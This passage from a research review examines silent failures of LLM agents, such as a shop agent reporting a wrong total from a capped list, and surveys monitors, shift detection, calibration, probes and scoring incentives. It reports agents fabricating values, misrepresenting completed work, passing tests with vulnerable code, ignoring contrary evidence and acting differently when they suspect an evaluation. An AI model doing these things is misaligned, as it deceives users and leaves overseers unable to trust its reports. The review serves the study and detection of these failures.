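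A second variation added a short clause to the agent's instructions, telling it to report unavailable data and never to state a value it had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. It fell from 15% to 6% after denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% after partial results. The shop's agent could follow such an instruction and still report $5,000, since it did obtain all hundred of its records from a tool. Kraishan tried a different instruction, to check each result, and it did not improve detection either.

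### A monitor that checks the arithmetic

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that reads the agent's log. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews every later step and can send the agent a correction, such as an instruction to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. It can send at most five corrections per run.

The monitor also examines the final answer. In an early version, the researchers simply asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. This worked badly. Of 118 rejections, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones, because the model had no way to know the right answer. The later version leaves most of the work to ordinary code:

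- For a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates the value from the rows the agent retrieved, and rejects the answer if the two differ.
- For other answers, it extracts the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool's output.
- If the answer contains no value to check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
- Only then does a model look at the answer, and only to decide whether it addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

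After a rejection, the agent revises its answer once, so a mistaken rejection need not ruin a good run. With the full monitor, correct runs rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. For Haiku, correct answers fell by 5.7 points and fabrication by 6.9 points, which raised its signalled share from 49% to about 72%. The monitor adds an average of 6.4 model calls per run, most of them for supervising the steps.

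But after partial results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the code checks alone it did not fall. The step-by-step supervision starts when an error appears, and a shortened response contains none. The monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. The code checks compare the answer with what the tools returned, and a total computed from incomplete data matches that data. If the shop had used this monitor, the monitor would have added up the same 100 records and confirmed the $5,000. To catch the mistake, it would have needed a figure from another source, such as the number of orders the service holds.

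### Finished runs, poor answers

Kaynar and colleagues chose their nine faults themselves, and the number of runs with each fault depended on how many tasks it fitted. Iannillo and colleagues wanted a mix closer to what people encounter, so they injected faults in the proportions they had found in 57,240 public discussions of tool problems. Only about 19% of the mix was wrong or malformed output without an error message. Permanent faults made up 91% of the mix, and once one appeared, every later call it applied to also failed.

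The study tested two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and the six times larger gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks in three different harnesses. Another model scored the results out of ten. With the faults switched on, the average task-completion score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23.

Yet the smaller model completed 95.6% of its faulted runs and the larger one 91.1%. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57%. An operator who tracked only completion would have seen a modest dip and missed the drop in quality, which is the pattern of a gray failure. The scores measure quality, not honesty, so they don't show how many of the poor answers came with a warning.

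The scoring is also weak because an agent can score high on fulfilment without using its tools. In one run, an agent did unit conversions from memory instead of consulting the tool, and the judge gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for tool use. Agents did this about equally often whether or not there were faults. If fulfilment counts only when the agent also used its tools acceptably, the fulfilment score drops by 63% instead of 58%.

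The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one when tools failed, but the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a modest effect in either direction. The two models also scored about the same without faults, so the comparison tests the effect of size more than that of ability. Iannillo and colleagues suspect that the harness matters more. Agents in LangChain, one of the three harnesses, lost nearly a point less than those in the other two, but the evidence for this difference is borderline, and LangChain's agents also met far fewer faults than those in one of the other harnesses.

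### Silent failures without a broken tool

Agents also fail silently when every tool works. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents built with popular frameworks, without injecting any faults, and sorted their failures by cause. About 75% of the failures were silent, meaning the run ended normally with a plausible-looking but useless answer. Nearly half of all failures were answers with missing or insufficient detail, and 28% were answers with wrong facts. Another 16% were empty answers, which appear to count as explicit failures, along with exceptions and timeouts.

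GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete but wrong answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain. A monitor that looks for empty answers would catch many of Gemini's failures but few of GPT-4o-mini's.

Agents can write insecure code without causing the test failures that developers rely on every day to spot problems. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security-related programming tasks and obtained 1,030 usable runs. Automatic checks flagged 252 candidate cases of code that passed its functional tests but was open to attack. Manual review confirmed 170 of them, or 16.5% of the runs.

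In one of these tasks, an agent had to repair a program that built a system command from user input, which lets attackers insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. All tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. In almost half of the 170 failures, the agent likewise left out a protection the task called for. In another 31% it introduced a new weakness, and in the rest it added a defence that an attacker could get around. Some of the frameworks include an agent that reviews the code. In the 87 cases that made up the three most common failure patterns in those frameworks, the reviewer let the flaw through.

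### Why the rates differ

These percentages look comparable but are not, mainly because they have different denominators.

| Study | Share of what? | What counts as silent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | All runs with a planned tool fault | A wrong or unsupported value stated as fact | 17.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | Failures only, with no injected faults | A plausible answer that is wrong or lacks detail | about 75% |
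| Bai and colleagues | All usable coding runs | Code that passes its tests but is vulnerable | 16.5% |

The 17.3% that Kaynar and colleagues found amounts to 32% of failures. That is still less than half of MAESTRO's 75%, but differences in grading may explain much of the remaining gap. Kaynar and colleagues count an answer that states no result as an honest failure, while MAESTRO counts an answer with too little detail as a silent one. If every such answer in MAESTRO were an honest failure, its silent share would drop to 28%. Probably only some of them are, but even a single answer can be hard to classify. Ma and colleagues describe a reply in which the agents apologised and said that their tools could not determine the country in question. It reads like an honest failure, but one judging model classified it as an empty answer and another as wrong facts.

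The 16.5% does not estimate how common these failures are, because Bai and colleagues chose the tasks for their second and third rounds to learn more about patterns from earlier rounds. That is a sensible way to build a catalogue of failures. They also reviewed only code that their automatic checks had flagged, so they may have missed other weaknesses.

Results also depend on how long a fault lasts. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, a timeout cleared on half of all retries, and agents reached the right answer in 60% of those runs. Nearly all the faults in the mix used by Iannillo and colleagues were permanent, so an agent had to find another way to the answer, if there was one. The faults in Kraishan's study occurred once and then disappeared. Rabanser and colleagues found agents' robustness to faults close to its ceiling. These results vary so much that a reader who saw only one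 of them could be misled about how well agents handle faults.

There is little evidence so far that newer models handle silent tool faults better than GPT-4o-mini and the Llama 3.1 models, which date from 2024. In a test by Dip and colleagues, three frontier models without safeguards reported a wrong count in 59.0–89.4% of faulted runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate.

### What developers report about newer models

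Developers of frontier models now test whether their models make false claims about completed work, and newer models do much better on these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such evaluations. The first uses coding tasks chosen to elicit misrepresentations of the work, such as reports of actions the model did not take or checks it did not run. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The second asks a question that normally requires a web search while the search tool is unavailable, and records whether the model discloses this in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a later version of the two tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates were nearly 8 and nearly 16 times those of its direct successor, GPT-6 Sol, respectively.

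OpenAI warns that the coding tasks do not reflect how often models misreport their work in ordinary use. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions meant to prevent such behaviour in its products. A tenfold improvement is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could be a drop from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

Anthropic asked its models to summarise a coding session in which tests were failing and features were missing, according to Digital Applied (2026), a website that went through Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" and more often goes along with instructions to assert things it knows to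 be false.

All of these evaluations show the model evidence of a failure, such as a missing search tool or failed tests, and measure whether it reports the failure. The denied permission in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues is a similar case, and an instruction to be honest helped there too. The shop's agent has a different problem. It has no evidence that anything is missing, so even a perfectly honest agent may report $5,000.

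### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer injects a fault into *n* runs and sees no silent failure. If the true rate of silent failure under that fault is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

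The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Thirty clean runs show only that the rate is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. A single silent failure among the *n* runs raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

In the experiment on returned content, DeepSeek never fabricated when the tool reported that the data was unavailable, across 27 tasks with three runs each. If all 81 runs were independent, this would put an upper limit of 3.7% on its fabrication rate. But runs of the same task are hardly independent, since an agent that handles a task well once will probably do so again. Counting each task as one test raises the limit to about 11%.

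Only runs in which the fault took effect belong in *n*. In 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Kraishan set aside 226 of 1,920 trials for the same reason. The limit of 3/*n* also holds only if the grader recognises every silent failure. If it catches 80%, the limit rises to 3.75/*n*.

A more serious limitation is that the result holds only for the faults tested. DeepSeek fabricated in 5.5% of all faulted runs but in 27.2% of those with partial results. A developer who tests it with 300 timeouts learns nothing about how it handles shortened lists, and one who includes three shortened lists has a 39% chance of seeing no fabrication. Iannillo and colleagues drew their mix of faults from thousands of real reports, but it contains no shortened responses.

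Agents may also behave differently in tests than in deployment. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in an evaluation in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, good test results overstate how well it will behave in deployment.

To estimate how many silent failures to expect in service, an operator needs to know how often each fault occurs as well as how the agent responds. Suppose that 2% of the shop's runs hit a timeout and 0.5% receive a shortened list, and that its agent fabricates totals at the average rates Kaynar and colleagues found, 14.7% after a timeout and 38.3% after a shortened list. Tool faults would then cause about five fabricated totals in 1,000 runs, two of them from shortened lists. Before the update to the order service,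 though, the shop would have estimated that shortened lists never occurred.

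## Can an agent tell that conditions have changed?

The shop could not have learned about the shortened lists from tests run before the update, so a person or a program has to notice the change while the agent is in use. Developers of simpler machine learning systems faced the same problem before language-model agents existed, and one solution was to compare the data a system receives in use with the data it was trained on.

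### Comparing new data with old

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested this idea on image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class such as "cat" or "ship". The method checks whether a batch of new pictures came from the same distribution as the old ones. Even a small picture has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and statistical tests become weak with so many values per example, so the method reduces each picture to a few numbers and tests those.

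The reduction that worked best overall was the classifier's own output: ten probabilities, one for each class. For each of the ten numbers, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the old values and the new ones,

Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of pictures whose number is at most z. The test converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so the method reports a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

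Across many artificial shifts, such as added noise, rotated pictures and missing classes, this procedure detected an average of 19% with 10 new pictures, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. Twenty pictures were enough to detect about half of the large shifts, but small shifts took 10,000. A detected shift doesn't always reduce accuracy. In one test, a classifier trained on objects photographed from one side lost no accuracy on pictures of the other side, although the procedure correctly detected a shift. To find out whether a shift matters, someone has to label the most unusual new pictures and check the classifier's accuracy on them.

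The method is hard to apply to agents. Users of a commercial model usually don't know what data it was trained on, so they have no old sample for comparison. The shop could use logs of its earlier runs to at least check whether conditions differ from last month's. But the method also needs many separate examples, and a run of 50 steps is closer to one long example, because each step depends on the steps before it. *Failing Loudly* points out that with a single example the task becomes anomaly detection, and it leaves correlated data streams as an open question. An agent's own actions also change what it sees. If it starts to use a different tool, the responses will look new even though no tool has changed.

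A test that checks only some properties of the data can also miss a shift. The 100 orders that the shop's agent received average $50, the same as the full list, so a test on order values might find nothing unusual. A test on the number of records per response would detect the drop immediately, but the shop would have to choose to track that count before it knew what was going to change.

### Answering only when confident

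A developer can monitor the agent's confidence instead of its inputs. In selective prediction, the agent answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the agent answer a smaller share of tasks, but if it is right more often when it is more confident, a smaller share of its answers will be wrong.

Suppose an agent completes ten tasks. It gets seven right, with confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.55, and three wrong, with confidences of 0.86, 0.65 and 0.40.

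| Threshold | Answers given | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removes the last wrong answer but also two right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. If a wrong answer costs the shop $500 and an abstention costs $50 of somebody's time, the agent should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 10%. A threshold of 0.90 achieves this only if answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 are right 90% of the time.

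Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to such a procedure by giving a range or set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the developer of the shop's agent has 99 earlier totals from various shops and knows the correct value of each. The developer sorts the agent's 99 errors by size and finds that the 95th smallest is $40. From then on, the agent reports each total plus or minus $40.

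The guarantee holds because, if the new total comes from the same process as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95, which would make it no more than $40.

After the update, the agent reports a range of $4,960 to $5,040, but the correct total is $24,000. The rank argument no longer applies, because the new error comes from a different process and will be larger than all 99 old ones. In Powell's terms, the proof is still correct but its assumption has failed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that many uncertainty methods assume independent cases from one distribution, which generally doesn't hold for agents that interact with an environment over many steps. The developer could restore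 the guarantee with 99 totals from after the update, but would first have to know that something had changed.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence can be good in two ways. It is well calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that when the agent states 80% confidence on a set of tasks, it succeeds on about 80% of them. It discriminates well if it is higher on successes than on failures. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

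An agent that succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks and assigns 70% confidence to each is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A threshold of 70% makes it answer everything, including the 30 tasks it fails, and a threshold of 71% makes it answer nothing. Another agent succeeds on half its tasks and assigns 99% confidence to every success and 95% to every failure. It is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97% would let through all its successes and none of its failures. Selective prediction depends on discrimination because a developer can raise the threshold to offset overconfidence, but no threshold can separate tasks with the same confidence.

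*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case close to the first of these two. Models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, then another agent built on the same model inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, while the success rate was 35%. A standard rescaling of the estimates, fitted to the known outcomes, cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, which is not clearly different from chance with 100 tasks.

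More information did not make the estimates more useful. All three models in the study were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the task was attempted than after seeing the finished solution, although the differences could be due to chance. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the work, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell over time on 97% of tasks, but by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, rather than to judge whether the solution was correct, reduced the overconfidence and may have helped two of the models tell successes from failures.

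A broader study suggests that calibration is the easier of the two to improve. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times and asked the agent to rate its confidence at the end.

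Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The τ-bench result rests on only 26 tasks, so an agent that fails five of them provides only five failures for comparison. Faulty tasks also affected the calibration scores, which were better on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly and confidently looks overconfident.

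The other measures also improved unevenly. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA over the two years. Agents often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on the next. The study scores this consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful attempts, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five gets only 0.36. Rewording a request without changing its meaning still reduced many models' accuracy.

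Robustness to faults, by contrast, was near its maximum for most models. The experimenters injected faults with a probability of 20%, including timeouts, failed logins and malformed responses. If each call fails independently one time in five, three attempts in a row fail in fewer than 1% of cases, so retrying gets past most of these faults, though retrying alone would not complete the shop's capped list. Most models also coped with renamed parameters, reordered fields and new date formats.

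Lin and colleagues show that calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run, because the run's chance of success also depends on how often errors occur together. Suppose an agent is correctly 90% confident in each of ten steps, and all ten must succeed. The run succeeds 35% of the time if errors are independent, 90% of the time if they all occur in the same runs, and never if no two occur in the same run. In the paper's experiments with four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of the current step.

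Even a well-founded doubt helps only if the agent acts on it. In one test in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), an agent identified what made a task impossible in 84% of cases but stopped and gave the right reason in only 41%. This gap has much to do with how developers train models.

### Reading the model's internal state

An agent's internal state might contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its output. Each layer of a language model turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model already produces the hidden states. The main question is whether a probe trained on familiar tasks still works on unfamiliar ones.

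Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to test how well they work under distribution shift. They scored each method on how well it picks out the worst answers for rejection, where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is no better than rejecting at random. For short answers by the model Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best probes scored 0.63 on the kind of data it was trained on. It scored 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets, and 0.26 after training on a single other dataset for the same type of task. A simpler signal, the probability that the model gave to its own answer, scored 0.57. This signal needs no training data, so there is no mismatch between training and test data. Under a shift, only one probe-based method beat it on this model's short answers, and only in the mildest condition. No method worked well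 for long answers under a shift when judged by the study's main grading method.

The hidden states still contain information about whether an answer is correct after the data change. Stacey and colleagues found that new probes trained on the new data worked well again, so the shift changes how the hidden states relate to correctness. A developer could therefore repair a probe after a shift, but would need to know about the shift and have correct answers for the new data, as with conformal prediction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that even superficial rewording weakens the signals of truthfulness inside models.

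Some probes are more reliable under shift. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe trained once kept an average advantage of 0.10 over the model's own confidence under three kinds of shift: new vocabulary, new distracting text and more interfering material. The advantage was positive for all six models tested. But each shift changed only one feature of a single narrow task, in which the model had to track what belongs to what in its input.

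Evidence from programming is mixed. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked models whether programs were correct and tried to predict when the verdicts could be trusted. One method first located the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, by copying parts of the hidden state from one run into another and checking whether the verdict changed. When the programming language changed, a probe on that part still predicted better than the model's own confidence, but only for one of two models. No method transferred reliably from one benchmark to another.

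The first results for whole agent runs looked impressive. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes predicted eventual failure in a text-based crafting game with an AUROC of up to 0.86 after the first round. In an online-shopping task, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third.

Such a score can be high even if the probe detects nothing about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor can ignore the runs themselves and assign a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first task and 90% to every attempt at the second. Its AUROC is then 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within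 either task.

The researchers therefore compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Early in a run, hidden-state probes reached an average AUROC of about 0.51 for both models tested. For one of them, there were enough runs to rule out values above about 0.55. Signals from the agents' visible behaviour grew stronger later in a run. In one collection of runs, their AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. These signals were weaker for more capable models. Among 17 models, the AUROC was 0.83 for the least capable and below 0.5 for the two most capable. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues caution that this is only an association, since the models differ in other ways.

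The shop's agent performs the same task every month, so a probe that recognises hard tasks would rate the order total as equally low risk before and after the update. The shop needs a signal that separates this month's run from last month's, but the evidence for such a signal is weakest early in a run, when the short list arrives.

### Visible and invisible shifts

A shift is much easier to notice with a record of how the environment should look. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed how tools appeared to a model but not what they did. They renamed parameters, left outdated examples in the descriptions and added similar-looking tools. A validator written in ordinary code then compared each of the model's tool calls with the tool's current definition.

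The model, Qwen3.5-9B, made 22 errors in one benchmark and 45 in another on tasks it had solved before the changes. The validator could detect 20 of the 22 and all 45, because the calls lacked a tool name or a required field, or were invalid in some other way. Sending these invalid calls back to the model with a description of the error raised accuracy from 72% to 81% on the first benchmark and from 58% to 81% on the second. Merely repeating the request barely improved accuracy.

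The validator did less well on the full benchmarks, which include tasks the model had failed before the changes. It caught 63 of 85 errors on one and 73 of 84 on the other, missing about one error in five because the call was valid but wrong. The researchers also designed the changes themselves and kept every tool's behaviour the same. The order service changed its behaviour but kept its call format, so this validator would approve every request by the shop's agent.

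When the rules change but the interface does not, an agent can detect the change only from the consequences of its actions. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) studies agents that store past experiences and consult them before acting. Its system, also called GLOVE, compares each new outcome with the stored outcomes of the same action in the same situation. If several new outcomes in a row were rare or absent in the past, the system repeats the action to learn its current effects and replaces the old memories.

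In some tests, the change was visible in the outcome of an action. On a simulated shopping site whose meanings had changed, an agent with a simple memory fell from 85% success to 0% because it kept following its old experiences. With GLOVE, it stayed at 85%. In other tests, only the reward changed. After the rewards in a game about crossing a frozen lake were reversed without notice, the agent with a simple memory scored 50 without GLOVE and 97.5 with it. GLOVE could detect this change only because the game still reported a score after the agent acted. GLOVE did not always help. After a hidden change on the shopping site, one type of agent scored 75 with or without it.

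An agent can also miss a change by avoiding the actions that would reveal it. In one version of the lake game, the agents learned that moving down led into a hole. Later the hole moved and the downward path became safe. One agent, which always trusted its latest experience, never moved down in 381 further actions, so it saw nothing to contradict its outdated memory. GLOVE solved this by deliberately testing doubtful memories, but this takes extra actions and is not acceptable when an action is dangerous or irreversible. For such cases, Yin and Du tested a slower version that sets the doubtful memory aside and waits for new evidence.

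### Two situations, one set of observations

Yin and Du state that an agent learning from experience cannot distinguish a shift from normal conditions if neither the interactions nor the feedback change. The same reasoning applies to any detector, and no improvement in models or probes can remove this limit.

Imagine two months at the shop. In month A, the shop really has 100 orders, and the service returns all of them. In month B it has 480, and the service returns the same 100 records with the same success code. The agent's history *h* is identical in both months. Any detector that works from *h* must therefore raise an alarm with the same probability,

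P(alarm | A) = P(alarm | B).

A detector that catches the capped list 90% of the time also raises a false alarm in 90% of months like A. This holds whether the detector is the agent itself, a probe on the agent's hidden states or a stronger model that reads the log, because none of them has any information that distinguishes the two cases.

The agent can still judge which situation is more likely. Suppose the shop recorded about 480 orders in every earlier month. If a cap of 100 appears in 1 month out of 200, and sales really fall to exactly 100 orders in 1 month out of 10,000, a list of 100 records is 50 times as likely to come from a cap as from a bad month. The agent then has good reason to withhold the total, although it hasn't proved that the list was capped. For a new shop that often has around 100 orders a month, the same list would not be suspicious.

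The agent can tell which month it is in only by requesting something that differs between the two. A request for the second page of orders returns an empty list in month A and another 100 records in month B. The harness can send this request every time, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to make it. But the request must return information that the fault has not affected. If the shop instead asked the service for the number of orders, and the update had also capped that number at 100, the two months would still look the same.

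## Why do agents answer when they should stop, and can training change that?

Requesting the second page of orders would show the agent that the shop's list is short, but the agent still has to act on what it learns. Agents frequently fail at this step. For example, Chen and colleagues tested an agent that identified what made a task impossible much more often than it stopped for that reason.

### Evidence that no agent used

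Wang and colleagues looked for the same gap in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which such teams failed to answer research questions. For each run, an annotator read the full log, found the earliest error that led to the failure, and looked for anything in the log that contradicted the error before the run failed.

The annotator found such evidence in 68 of the 95 runs (72%). In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. One agent whose job was to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

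Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the team soon got stuck in the same way.

Claude, a language model, did all of this annotation, and Wang and colleagues report no check of how often people would agree with it. They could compare it with human judgement only on where errors occurred. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the step that decided the failure, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mark 59% of the time. This is some evidence of how well Claude locates errors, but not of how obvious the contrary evidence was to the agent, because a reader with the whole log can spot a contradiction more easily than an agent in the middle of a task.

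The sample included only failed runs, so the 88% also doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence. Suppose agents meet contrary evidence in 1,000 runs, correct themselves and succeed in 900, and ignore it and fail in 100. A study of only the failures would find that agents ignored the evidence every time, although they did so in just 10% of runs. The actual study does support the conclusion that these agents seldom failed for lack of information.

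In some of the failures, no agent decided to answer. In the Magentic-One runs described earlier, for example, the harness issued a final answer that no agent had produced, so no training of the model would have prevented it. The collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25 runs that ended this way, most often the one that browses the web.

### Why guessing pays

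*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the guessing to how researchers score models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a chance *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

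Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers in this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software. An agent that reports it cannot fix a bug gets the same zero as one that delivers a broken repair. Several of the benchmarks also use a language model as the grader, which sometimes accepts wrong answers, so an agent can earn points by bluffing even when it has no chance of being right.

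Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess. The effect is more direct in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward is one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including declining to answer, the training itself favours guessing.

Guessing starts earlier, when a model first learns from a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should be expected to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but ordinary scoring doesn't reward that.

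Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a user wants answers only when the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper itself prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but that would put the threshold at two thirds.)

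| Chance of being right | Average score without a penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

In the earlier example, a wrong total cost the shop $500 and abstaining cost $50. Compared with abstaining, a right total saves $50 and a wrong one costs another $450, which is nine times as much. A penalty of nine points corresponds to *t* = 0.9, the same threshold as before.

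Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in each question's instructions. One model can then adapt to every threshold, and testers can check whether it answers less often at 0.9 than at 0.5. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does well under a strict grader and badly under a lenient one, so no model is best in general. Kalai and colleagues also want this change in the main benchmarks rather than in extra tests for hallucination, because a developer gains little from a good result on one extra test if the same caution lowers the model's score on nine others.

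The formula is only as good as the model's estimate of *p*. The shop's agent has no sign that its $5,000 total is wrong, so it would report that figure whether the penalty is 3 or 9. The scheme also penalizes all wrong answers equally, although a total that is off by $10 harms the shop far less than one that is off by $19,000.

### How much current models guess

Models from different companies now differ widely in how much they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" estimates how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.

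Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, lists the lowest rate as 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. The difference in settings probably explains little of a gap this wide.

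A developer can reduce guessing a good deal between one model and the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, and accuracy did not fall. The 51% cannot be compared directly with the later 59%, because Artificial Analysis changed its question set in October.

The hallucination rate can mislead when it is reported without accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 20. Its rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, even though it gives the same number of wrong answers.

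Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, in which a wrong answer cancels a right one. This is the penalty scheme with *t* = 0.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort gave 68% right answers and had a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which together with its rate of 11% implies about 59% right answers and 5% wrong ones. The order of the two models depends on the penalty:

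| Scoring | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 68 | about 59 |
| Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
| Penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | about 2 | about 45 |

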